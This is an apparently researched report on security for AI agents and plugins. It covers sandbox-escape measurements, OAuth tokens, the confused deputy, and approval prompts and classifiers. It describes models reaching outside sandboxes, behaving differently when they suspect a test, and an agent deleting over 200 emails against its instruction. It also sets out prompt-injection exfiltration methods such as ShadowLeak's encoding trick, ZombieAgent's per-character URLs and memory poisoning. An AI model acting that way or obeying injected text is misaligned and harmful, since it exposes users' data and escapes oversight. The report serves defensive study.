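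Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that in 43% of a separate set of audits, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether the effect made the model look better or worse. O'Rahilly told WIRED that, in other experiments, Claude behaved more responsibly when it took a scenario to be real. If that holds for Siren, the scores may be too pessimistic. The edited transcript of Mythos 5 is a reason for some caution, although it involved an older model.

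Anthropic also used Siren to test remedies. The easiest was to tell the model what kind of sandbox it was in and give it six rules about the sandbox's boundaries, which made it 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. One of the rules was to stop and say so when the task needed something the model did not have. Removing deadlines and warnings changed little. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Providing a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox also helped, perhaps because it gave the model an alternative to exploiting the hole or giving up.

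O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, also tested auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios. Unauthorised use fell to zero for five of the models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because every sandbox the models were tempted to leave had a deliberate hole, and Anthropic warns that the remedies are no substitute for configuring a sandbox properly. The scenarios also had no attacker. An attacker could use a prompt injection to tell the model to ignore all six rules, but could not use one to give a network connection to a sandbox that has none.

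## Acting through the user's accounts on other services

A plugin that sorts someone's email needs access to the real mailbox, so it can't work in a sandbox without a network connection. The user has to grant the platform some of their authority over the account. The plugin layer can limit that authority and keep the credentials away from the model, but a prompt injection may still lead the model to use the account on an attacker's behalf.

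### Connecting an account

ChatGPT's apps connect to accounts through OAuth, which gives the platform a revocable token instead of the user's password. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains how the company handles these tokens. Connecting a Gmail account goes roughly as follows:

1. The user asks to connect Gmail, and ChatGPT sends their browser to Google's sign-in page with a list of the scopes it wants.
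2. The user signs in there. The password goes to Google, and ChatGPT never receives it.
3. Google shows the user the scopes, such as reading mail or sending it, and the user agrees or refuses.
4. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to ChatGPT with a short-lived code, which OpenAI's servers exchange for tokens.
5. OpenAI encrypts and stores a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that it uses to obtain access tokens, which expire quickly.
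6. When the model later writes a call to search the mailbox, the platform obtains an access token, attaches it to the request and discards it soon afterwards.
7. Gmail checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the request, then returns the results.

OpenAI typically revokes and deletes the stored credentials when someone switches the app off or when the user's account is deleted.

In a company's workspace, an administrator has to make an app available before employees can connect their own accounts to it. A company can also claim its email domain with OpenAI, which stops employees from connecting their work accounts to a personal ChatGPT account. Claiming the domain does not stop them from connecting their work accounts to other AI products.

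### Why the model never sees the token

OpenAI keeps tokens out of prompts and everything else the model reads. A prompt injection can lead a model to repeat text from its context, including any token there. An attacker who obtained a token could use it to contact Gmail from their own computer, without ChatGPT's confirmations or logs, until the token expired or someone revoked it. Without the token, an attacker exploiting the model has to work through the platform, one tool call at a time.

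However, the model can use a token without seeing it, because the platform attaches the token to any call that the rules permit, including one triggered by a prompt injection. An attacker who can get the model to make these calls has little need to steal the token.

Gmail has no way to check whether the user wanted a particular call, such as one that sends an email, because the token shows only that the user once connected ChatGPT to the account. Companies that run their own MCP servers can also check a certificate proving that a connection comes from ChatGPT, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't replace checking what the user is allowed to do.

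### The confused deputy

A program in this position is a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it would write debugging notes. The compiler kept its own usage statistics in a file in its home folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that folder, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

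Hardy found no easy way to fix the compiler. A check for the billing file's name would have protected only that file. A ban on writing debugging notes anywhere in the folder would have blocked people with a good reason to put them there. The code had been correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became unsafe only when Tymshare added the extra permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file.

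Tymshare tried letting programs switch between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer must give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and a customer without access to the billing records cannot give it a capability for those records.

When each user connects their own account to ChatGPT, the platform has only that user's authority in the conversation, so one user can't ask it to open another's mail. The attacker is usually a third person who wrote something the model reads. For example, the author of a web page can't open the user's mailbox, but can put instructions on the page to fetch a particular email, which the platform has the authority to do.

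OpenAI also offers companies a connection that is closer to Hardy's compiler. An administrator signs in once with privileged credentials, and OpenAI builds a searchable index of the company's files, including a copy of the rules about who may read each one. OpenAI's software has access to far more than any one employee should see, so it has to apply the rules itself with every search. It updates its copy of the rules hourly, so an employee who loses access to a file might still find it through ChatGPT for a short time.

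Capabilities would help with some plugin tasks. If a user picks one document and the platform gives the model access to only that document, text on a web page can't make the model open a different one. Capabilities would help less when a user asks which emails still need an answer, because the model needs access to most of the inbox for that task.

### Rehberger's cross-plugin attacks

Johann Rehberger, whose theft of an email through ChatGPT is described above, first noticed the problem in a harmless case. A web page he had opened with ChatGPT led the chatbot to search for flights through the Expedia plugin, although he hadn't asked it to. Rehberger then looked for a plugin with more valuable access and found Zapier's, which could use OAuth to reach a person's email, files and workplace messages.

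Zapier's plugin made the email theft possible. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* points out that anyone who could add text to the malicious web page, for example in a comment, could have tried the same attack without owning the site.

Rehberger called this cross-plugin request forgery, after an older browser attack called cross-site request forgery. In that attack, a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site or device, perhaps to change the firewall settings on their home router. If the visitor is signed in there, the browser may attach their login automatically, much as ChatGPT attaches a token.

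A page that forges a request in a browser normally can't read the reply, so the main danger is an unwanted change. With a plugin, however, ChatGPT puts the reply into the model's context, and a prompt injection can lead the model to send it to the attacker. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* therefore warns that read access is dangerous too. A plugin that can only read a mailbox might still expose contracts, medical letters and login codes. In some ways a leak is worse than an unwanted write action such as a strange calendar entry, which the user can delete, because a leak can't be undone.

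Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that the user had to complete while signed in. This protected Zapier's users, but every other plugin with similar access needed its own fix.

Rehberger downloaded the details of all 445 plugins approved at the time and found that 51, about 11%, used OAuth, which he took as a sign that a plugin could probably act for a user or reach private data. He tested only a few plugins, so his count doesn't measure how many were vulnerable. It also leaves out plugins that asked for passwords or keys directly, as ChatSSHPlug did.

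One of the vulnerable plugins, Chat with Code, worked with projects on GitHub. In Rehberger's demonstration, a malicious web page led ChatGPT to use the plugin to make all of a user's private projects public. The same weakness could have let an attacker steal private code or create new projects in the user's name, according to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*.

Rehberger had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little or no response. OpenAI added a rule that it would reject plugins that acted without the user's confirmation, but it had approved Chat with Code anyway. Then a Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had posted an issue on GitHub by itself, apparently by accident, while Chat with Code was enabled. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers, and OpenAI removed the plugin a few hours later for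 breaking the confirmation rule.

The Reddit case was a real unwanted action, though it was minor and apparently involved no attacker. Rehberger's attacks were demonstrations. OpenAI removed the dangerous plugin Chat with Code, but that didn't change how ChatGPT handled instructions from web pages, so Rehberger kept calling for protection in the platform itself.

He had also advised plugin developers not to trust a request just because ChatGPT sent it. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy*, its guidance for plugin developers, now gives similar advice. It tells developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers, to check every input, and to enforce scopes on every tool call.

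### Flaws in the sign-in itself

Some plugin attacks don't involve misleading a model at all. In March 2024, Salt Labs, the research division of Salt Security, published three flaws in the way ChatGPT and some of its plugins used OAuth. SC Media describes them:

- **ChatGPT:** An attacker could create a plugin and send the victim a link that completed its installation. If the victim was signed in to ChatGPT, one click installed the plugin without asking them, and it could then collect information from their conversations.
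- **PluginLab:** This toolkit for building plugins issued sign-in credentials without checking who had requested them. An attacker who knew someone's email address could use AskTheCode, a plugin built with it, to read that person's private GitHub projects. The victim didn't have to click anything.
- **Charts by Kesem AI and several other plugins:** These didn't check the address to which they sent a user's credentials. An attacker could alter a sign-in link so that the credentials went to the attacker when the victim clicked it.

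Salt Labs reported the flaws to OpenAI and the plugin developers in July and September 2023, and all of them fixed the problems before publication. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws, according to TechTarget.

A developer could fix each of these flaws by adding a missing check. PluginLab, for instance, needed to confirm that the person requesting a user's credentials was that user. But better OAuth code would not have prevented Rehberger's email theft, because the token was valid, it belonged to the right user, and its scope covered the request.

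### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Two years after Rehberger's demonstrations, the security company Radware found a way to steal data with a single email. The attack, called *ShadowLeak*, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources and writes a report. It required the user to have connected the agent to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

The attacker's email looked like ordinary office correspondence, but it contained instructions that could be hidden from a human reader, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's emails, the agent read the hidden text too. It found an employee's name and address in a different email and sent them to a server the researchers controlled. The user saw no warning, and because the request came from OpenAI's computers, the employer's security software couldn't have intercepted it.

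This took the researchers several attempts. The agent refused simple requests to send personal data to an outside address and treated the unfamiliar address as suspicious. Telling it to encode the data first, supposedly for security, made the attack reliable. Radware thinks this worked because the software that later handled the request received a harmless-looking string of characters instead of a person's name and address. If that's right, part of the weakness was that OpenAI had placed the check after the point where the model could disguise the data.

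Radware reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests but didn't state how many tests it ran. It also sells protection for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. ShadowLeak was a demonstration, and Radware reported no real victims. Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

After the repair, ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the researcher Zvika Babo got around this. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for a letter, a digit or a space. ChatGPT could then spell out private information by choosing which ones to open.

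A leak like this is slower than putting a whole email into one address, but a short secret such as a six-digit login code would take only six requests. OpenAI's rule had stopped ChatGPT from writing data into an address, but ChatGPT could still leak data through the order in which it opened the addresses.

Babo also found a way to make the attack persist. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its long-term memory after it had used a connected account in the same chat, but not from reading its memory first and then opening the account. A malicious file could therefore plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email and follow its instructions each time the user sent a message. The planted text could also do harm without stealing anything. In one demonstration, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give misleading medical advice.

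The attack could also spread. ChatGPT could collect addresses from the victim's inbox and leak them to the attacker's server, which would send the same malicious email to those addresses.

ZombieAgent was also a demonstration. Radware reported it on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published the details on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Fixes of this sort warrant some caution, because OpenAI repaired the route that Radware had used, and within two months Radware had found another to the same mailbox.

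### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026, the security company Check Point described an attack that crossed from one ChatGPT user's account to another's. ChatGPT's agents ran in separate containers, but the containers could share small pieces of information through an internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that an attacker could use this channel to send a prompt injection to another user's agent and steal data from that user's connected Gmail account.

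The case combined the two kinds of problem described above. OpenAI had left open a path between accounts, which is an ordinary security flaw, and the attack used it to misdirect an agent with valid access. Check Point carried out the attack as a demonstration. OpenAI has closed the path, which should stop this attack, but an agent can still receive a prompt injection through an email or a web page.

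An attack earlier in the year did real harm, though it involved Context.ai rather than ChatGPT. Context.ai offered an AI office product that people could connect to their Google accounts. According to Trend Micro, malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026, and attackers later used stolen OAuth tokens to get into the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. They exposed settings from a reportedly limited number of customers' projects, and such settings often include passwords and keys for other services.

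Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai wrote in its *Security Update* that at least one Vercel employee appeared to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's configuration seems to have accepted. Context.ai has since shut down the product.

The break-in started with malware and stolen tokens, so keeping tokens out of a model's context would not have prevented it. Narrower permissions would have limited what the thieves could do with the stolen tokens.

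### Narrowing a scheduling assistant's access

OpenAI tells plugin developers to request only the scopes, or permissions, they need. Suppose Dana wants an assistant to arrange meetings with colleagues. The developer could request full access to her email, calendar, contacts and files, since all of these might occasionally be useful. Or the developer could request permission only to see when Dana and her colleagues are busy and to add events to Dana's calendar. Services divide permissions differently, and some may not offer any this narrow.

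The table lists what an attacker could reach in each case, either by misleading the model or by stealing the token.

| | Broad scopes | Minimal scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Read every message, including login codes; send messages as Dana; delete mail | Nothing |
| Calendar information | The titles, notes, guests and video links of all Dana's meetings | The times when Dana and her colleagues are busy |
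| Calendar changes | Move or delete any meeting; add false ones | Add false meetings and invite people to them |
| Contacts | Dana's whole address book | Nothing |
| Files | Read, change or share every document | Nothing |

The minimal scopes also make prompt injection less likely. Radware lists meeting invitations among the places where an attacker can hide instructions. An assistant with full calendar access would read the notes in a stranger's invitation, but one that sees only busy times would not receive them.

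Meeting invitations can still leak data, because they carry text to the people invited. If Dana had pasted something confidential into the chat, a prompt injection from another source could lead the assistant to copy it into a meeting's notes and invite the attacker. OpenAI lets administrators of business workspaces restrict what the model may put in particular fields, for example by allowing a mail tool to send only to company addresses. A similar rule for invitations would keep them from leaking text to outsiders, but it would also prevent Dana from using the assistant to invite a client to a meeting.

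Administrators can switch off an app's write actions in ChatGPT as well, all at once or individually. Enabling every read and write action also turns on a setting that automatically allows any actions the developer adds later, so administrators need to check that setting.

Such settings limit what a prompt injection can do through ChatGPT, but they don't necessarily narrow the token's scopes. If the token still permits sending email, a thief could use it to send email directly, even if the administrator has turned off that action in ChatGPT. Minimal scopes protect Dana against both prompt injection and token theft because her calendar and email services enforce them.

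These limits make the assistant less helpful. It can't tell a doctor's appointment from a tentative lunch, move a meeting that is already in the calendar, or find the email in which a colleague suggested Thursday. Dana can paste that email into the chat herself. If she has to do this often enough that it annoys her, the assistant can then ask for permission to read her mail, and she can weigh the convenience against giving it access to the rest of her inbox.

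## Asking the user before an action

Narrow scopes limit what Dana's assistant can do, but her calendar service cannot determine whether she wants a particular meeting. The platform can prompt her for approval before the assistant acts. This protects her only if she sees exactly what she is approving and the model cannot approve it for her.

### What a confirmation should show

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to email the quarterly figures to Priya in accounting. A good confirmation prompt shows the action (sending an email), the account it will be sent from, Priya's full address, and the text and attachment to be sent. A prompt such as "Allow access to Gmail?" would look the same if the assistant were sending the figures to a stranger.

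The platform should build the approval display from the tool call it is about to carry out. If the model writes the summary, a prompt injection can lead it to describe an email to a thief as an email to the intended recipient. The display also has to be complete, unlike Cursor's approval window, which left out the data being stolen. The platform should carry out exactly the call it displayed and ask again if any part of that call changes.

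Asking the user works well for email, where the fields of the call mostly reveal what will happen, but less well for programming commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for removing old build files and rebuilding a program. A file in each project defines what the command removes, so it deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. A user who sees only the command can't tell which it will delete.

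### Zapier's authenticated approval

After Rehberger's email theft, Zapier added a confirmation step on its own website, where users had to be signed in. The sign-in was important because ChatGPT did not have the user's Zapier login. Embrace The Red explains that an attacker could tell ChatGPT to open any link in the conversation, so the misled model could have used an ordinary approval link to approve its own request.

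Having the model ask for confirmation in the chat would have been an even weaker safeguard. ChatGPT sometimes did this unprompted, so Rehberger wrote in his injected text that it didn't need permission.

In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, a post asking for ideas on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif complained that approving each request on another site made the plugin worse to use. Zapier's method would also be less secure today if the model could operate a browser in which the user was already signed in to Zapier, because the approval has to happen somewhere the model can't click.

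### An inbox deleted without an attacker

Models also take harmful actions when nobody is misleading them. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She had told it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. It had performed well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

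The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens a long conversation to fit into the model's context. Her instruction existed only as a sentence in that context. If the email tool had required Yue to click before every deletion, losing the sentence would not have mattered.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The model took a wrong action in 130 of them, while only 21 involved prompt injection. In 28, the agent lost an instruction, much as Yue's did. Of the cases where the researchers could tell whether the damage was recoverable, 40% involved some permanent loss. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a misplaced file, so these figures don't show how often agents make mistakes, but they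 suggest that agents can make serious ones without an attacker.

A detailed confirmation prompt can catch an agent's mistakes if the user knows what the details should be. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt showing the job's name and owner, rather than just "Cancel the job?", would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake.

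### Deciding when to ask

Asking before every call would make most plugins tedious, so the platform needs some way to identify the risky ones. OpenAI's plugin guidelines require developers to give each tool three true-or-false labels:

- **readOnlyHint** is true if the tool only retrieves, calculates or previews something. It is false if the tool changes anything outside the conversation, saves something lasting or sends a message.
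- **destructiveHint** is true if a write action may be destructive or irreversible, such as deleting a file, cancelling an order or sending something the user can't recall. The existence of an undo button does not by itself make it false.
- **openWorldHint** is true if the tool deals with the public or with open-ended destinations, such as the web or any email address. A tool confined to one private account may use false.

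Five sample tools would get these labels:

| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the user's mailbox | true | false | false |
| Search the public web | true | false | true |
| Add a private event to the user's calendar | false | false | false |
| Delete a file from the user's private folder | false | true | false |
| Send an email to any address | false | true | true |

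A platform might run the first three tools automatically and ask the user before running the last two. But the mailbox search brings private messages and strangers' text into the conversation, even though it looks like the safest tool in the table. The labels also describe tools rather than individual calls, so an email to Dana's manager gets the same labels as one to a thief.

Developers supply the labels, so a careless or dishonest developer could mark a deletion tool as read-only. OpenAI's automated check may catch some incorrect labels, but the company says that labels "do not grant permission" and can't replace scope checks or human confirmation of irreversible operations.

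A platform could instead work out the labels from each tool's description. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried this with a language model and simulated a user who banned one category of action at a time. The system missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The descriptions were ordinary, and deliberately misleading ones might cause more errors.

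OpenAI's stated rules for user confirmation are stricter than some of its settings. Its App Security Whitepaper of June 2026 states that write operations on custom MCP servers, which companies add themselves, are "designed to always require explicit user confirmation", and it says something similar about external write actions in general. But it also says that administrators can choose how often ChatGPT asks, and that the loosest option allows broad use of apps, subject to OpenAI's other protections.

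OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for individual users: ChatGPT can ask about everything, ask only about changes, approve low-risk actions automatically, or allow all supported actions. The third applies unless another setting overrides it. The fourth is available only for some individual apps or accounts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. Actions such as sending a message, deleting a file, changing who can see a document or making a purchase may need extra review, and ChatGPT may refuse some of them without asking. A company that relies on the word "always" in the whitepaper should therefore check which setting its administrator has chosen.

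### Approval fatigue

People who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably fine, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem willing to object when a question looks worth reading.

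Suppose someone receives 40 requests a day and one in 2,000 is hostile. A hostile request then appears about every

2,000 ÷ 40 = 50 days,

among 1,999 harmless ones. If the user spends 15 seconds reading each request, that comes to ten minutes a day, or more than eight hours of reading for every hostile request. Few people would keep this up.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, the user in the example would stop one of the roughly seven hostile requests they would see in a year.

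The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real developers. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automatic reviewer. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before manual approval could be considered a dependable safeguard.

Some users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a sizeable minority of its own staff allowing Codex to run any command beginning with "python". Such commands can do almost anything.

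Asking more often can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks five times a day with one that asks 500 times, and treats the reviewer's attention as a limited resource that routine questions use up. Its results come from modelling rather than human subjects, but they agree with the decline that Anthropic measured. An attacker could also exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

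### Letting software review the actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action. Claude can read files, and edit those inside the project, without the classifier's approval. For riskier actions, a quick check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower one reconsiders anything it flags. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

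The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. This means a prompt injection on a web page never reaches it directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. But if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't check where the agent got the name.

OpenAI's Auto-review in Codex uses a second agent to decide whether to approve actions outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the remaining 720 and rejected seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of the rejected cases and asked the user in the other three.

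Outside researchers have tested auto mode on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used requests that were deliberately unclear about a task's scope or risk. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives that study's main result, which the table compares with the companies' own figures.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 1,053 dangerous commands | 86.4% |
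| Auto mode | The same commands | 11% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions that went too far | 17% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios | 81% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

Only the first two rows can be compared directly, because the other tests differ in difficulty. In that study, the human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding an inattentive person to the classifier would have achieved very little.

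The 81% figure arose because many of the risky changes were edits to project files. Auto mode allows these edits without review because a developer can inspect them later. This may be reasonable for ordinary edits, but an agent can sometimes cause the same damage by editing a settings file as by running a command.

Anthropic also looked into the 17%, and in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated vague evidence as the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers could also mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and do not expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

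The earlier version of auto mode also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. For the user with 40 requests a day, that would mean one false alarm about every six days, or eight for each hostile request. This is manageable, and a classifier that caught 89% of hostile requests would let through fewer than one a year. These estimates assume that results from coding carry over to email and shopping, which is uncertain.

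Reviewers can do better by looking at what a command does. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a copy of the project with the network off, records the effects and gives them to a second model. If the second model rejects them, the system restores the earlier state. In one set of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six other systems. In a second set, where ordinary-looking tools hid harmful code, the figures were 7.8% and at least 35.3%. Caper blocked only 1% of matching safe tasks.

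The researchers built the second set themselves and ran auto mode with a classifier model that was not Anthropic's, so the results don't show how much better Caper would do than the real product. Caper also depends on being able to reverse the command, so a platform couldn't use it to test sending an email to Priya.

### Standing rules, undo and limits

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to let users decide in advance. In the forum post *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a ChatGPT user described approving every small update to a project tracker in Notion and asked for permissions that would cover selected pages or last 30 minutes. Such permissions are fairly safe because they are narrow and expire.

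However, the rules people write may not settle many actions. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Some participants were asked to approve each action, and others were asked only when a model referred an action to them. The third group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

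People who set rules blocked 97 of 245 unwanted actions (40%), compared with 60% for those who approved everything individually and 54% for those with the automatic reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. Perhaps having set rules made them feel safer, though the study can't establish this. Some of that group also joined later, without random assignment.

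An automatic reviewer that refers hard cases to users still depends on their decisions. Yan's reviewer referred all seven unwanted actions to the user, and those that went ahead did so because the user approved them.

Being able to undo an agent's actions makes some questions to the user unnecessary. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. But undoing changes can't make a leaked password secret again, and it doesn't help users who are tired of reviewing and accept all the staged changes at the end of the task without reading them.

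For actions that have effects outside the user's computer, a short delay can give the user time to cancel. If the platform holds Dana's email for ten minutes, she can stop it if she notices the wrong address in that time. A spending limit caps the loss without anyone having to judge the purchase. A limit of $50 a week prevents a misled shopping assistant from buying a television, but the assistant can still waste $50 every week until someone checks the statement. Limits and delays work best alongside a clear notice of what the agent has done.

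### Agents that act while the user is away

A confirmation normally lets users check an action against something they asked for, but OpenAI's Dots may propose actions that nobody requested. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

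OpenAI limits what Dots can do unprompted. Reynar (2026) reports in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that when the user isn't working with a dot, it reads connected apps with read-only tools to find ways to help. An early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice and prepared it, but sent it only after he approved. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval.

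This division between preparing and acting is sensible, and it would have saved Yue's emails if software had enforced it. But read-only research still exposes a dot to text written by strangers. A fraudster could email a fake invoice, and the dot might prepare the payment. The user would then see a suggestion from their own assistant, which may seem more trustworthy than the original email. When a proactive agent asks for confirmation, it should therefore also show what prompted the suggestion, ideally including the email itself and its sender's address.

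The user may also answer hours later, when the price has changed or a colleague has already paid the invoice. The platform should therefore check the details again before acting and let old approvals expire. Agents that compete with Dots, such as Meta's Muse, will need to solve the same problem if they act unprompted.

The plugin's designer also has to decide what happens when the user doesn't reply. Claude Code ends the task after repeated blocks if it is running without a screen where it can ask the user. Stopping is safer when the action is a deletion or a payment, but a delay can also harm the user. For example, a shop's price-matching deadline may pass while a refund request sits unread.

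## Reviewing, distributing and updating plugins

An approval prompt can show users what a plugin is about to do, but few users can judge whether its developer is honest. OpenAI tries to judge this for them by checking developers and their plugins before listing them in its directory. The checks have become stricter since 2023. Their main weakness is that many plugins run on the developer's own server, where the developer can change the software after OpenAI has approved it.

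### What the first store let through

For *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024), Yan, Wan and colleagues collected 1,038 plugins from OpenAI's first store. They monitored the store from November 2023, when it stopped accepting new plugins, until it closed in April 2024.

OpenAI required developers to put each plugin's manifest at a standard address on their own website. The researchers worked out the likely addresses from the links in the store and found 368 manifests. Under OpenAI's rules, users were not supposed to see some of the information in these files, but its design made the files easy to find.

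The researchers compared the manifests with what the store showed to users. In 69 plugins the two did not match: 34 had different names, eight had different descriptions and 27 had different links to legal documents. Some developers had probably forgotten to update one of the two. Others may have changed the name in the manifest, for example by adding "AAA", to get a better position in the store's alphabetical list.

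They also sent requests straight to the plugins' servers, without going through ChatGPT. Of 332 plugins tested this way, 173 (52%) returned valid data. Of these, 141 required no sign-in, 24 were supposed to require one, and eight accepted a token that anyone could copy from the manifest. ChatGPT's permissions and confirmations can't protect a server that also accepts direct requests from anyone. The 52% figure probably overstates the danger, though, because returning public data, such as a weather forecast, doesn't expose a secret. The 32 plugins with a broken or exposed sign-in are more worrying.

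The links to legal documents did not work for 271 plugins, and for another 118 they led to pages with no legal content, so users of more than a third of the plugins had no terms to read. Only 116 links led to a privacy policy. OpenAI required a link but, according to Yan and colleagues, did not review the linked page.

OpenAI's security team acknowledged the findings but considered the problems outside its scope. It had given Iqbal and colleagues a similar answer in 2023. When the researchers repeated their tests on the store's last day, 111 of the 173 servers still answered requests from outside ChatGPT. Some of the others may simply have shut down with the store. After the store closed, 417 of the plugins continued as GPTs, and 41 of those still answered such requests.

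### From submission to listing

A developer who wants to list a plugin today has to go through several steps. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describes them for plugins that use a server on the internet:

1. The developer proves their identity, or their connection to a business. OpenAI rejects plugins from unverified names.
2. The developer submits the server's address, a privacy policy, and sample prompts with the responses they should produce. If the service needs a sign-in, they also supply a demo account.
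3. OpenAI's software connects to the server and copies the names, descriptions, input fields and labels of its tools. OpenAI stores this copy with the submission.
4. OpenAI reviews the plugin, using automated scans, human reviewers or both.
5. If OpenAI approves the plugin, the developer decides when to publish it.

The identity check makes it harder for a banned developer to return under another name, and it gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible. It can't show that the developer is honest or competent.

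The review checks for some of the problems that occurred in the first store. For example, OpenAI rejects a plugin if its tools return personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention, or if its labels don't match what the tools do. OpenAI also commonly rejects plugins for more mundane reasons, such as a server that won't connect or a sample prompt that produces the wrong response.

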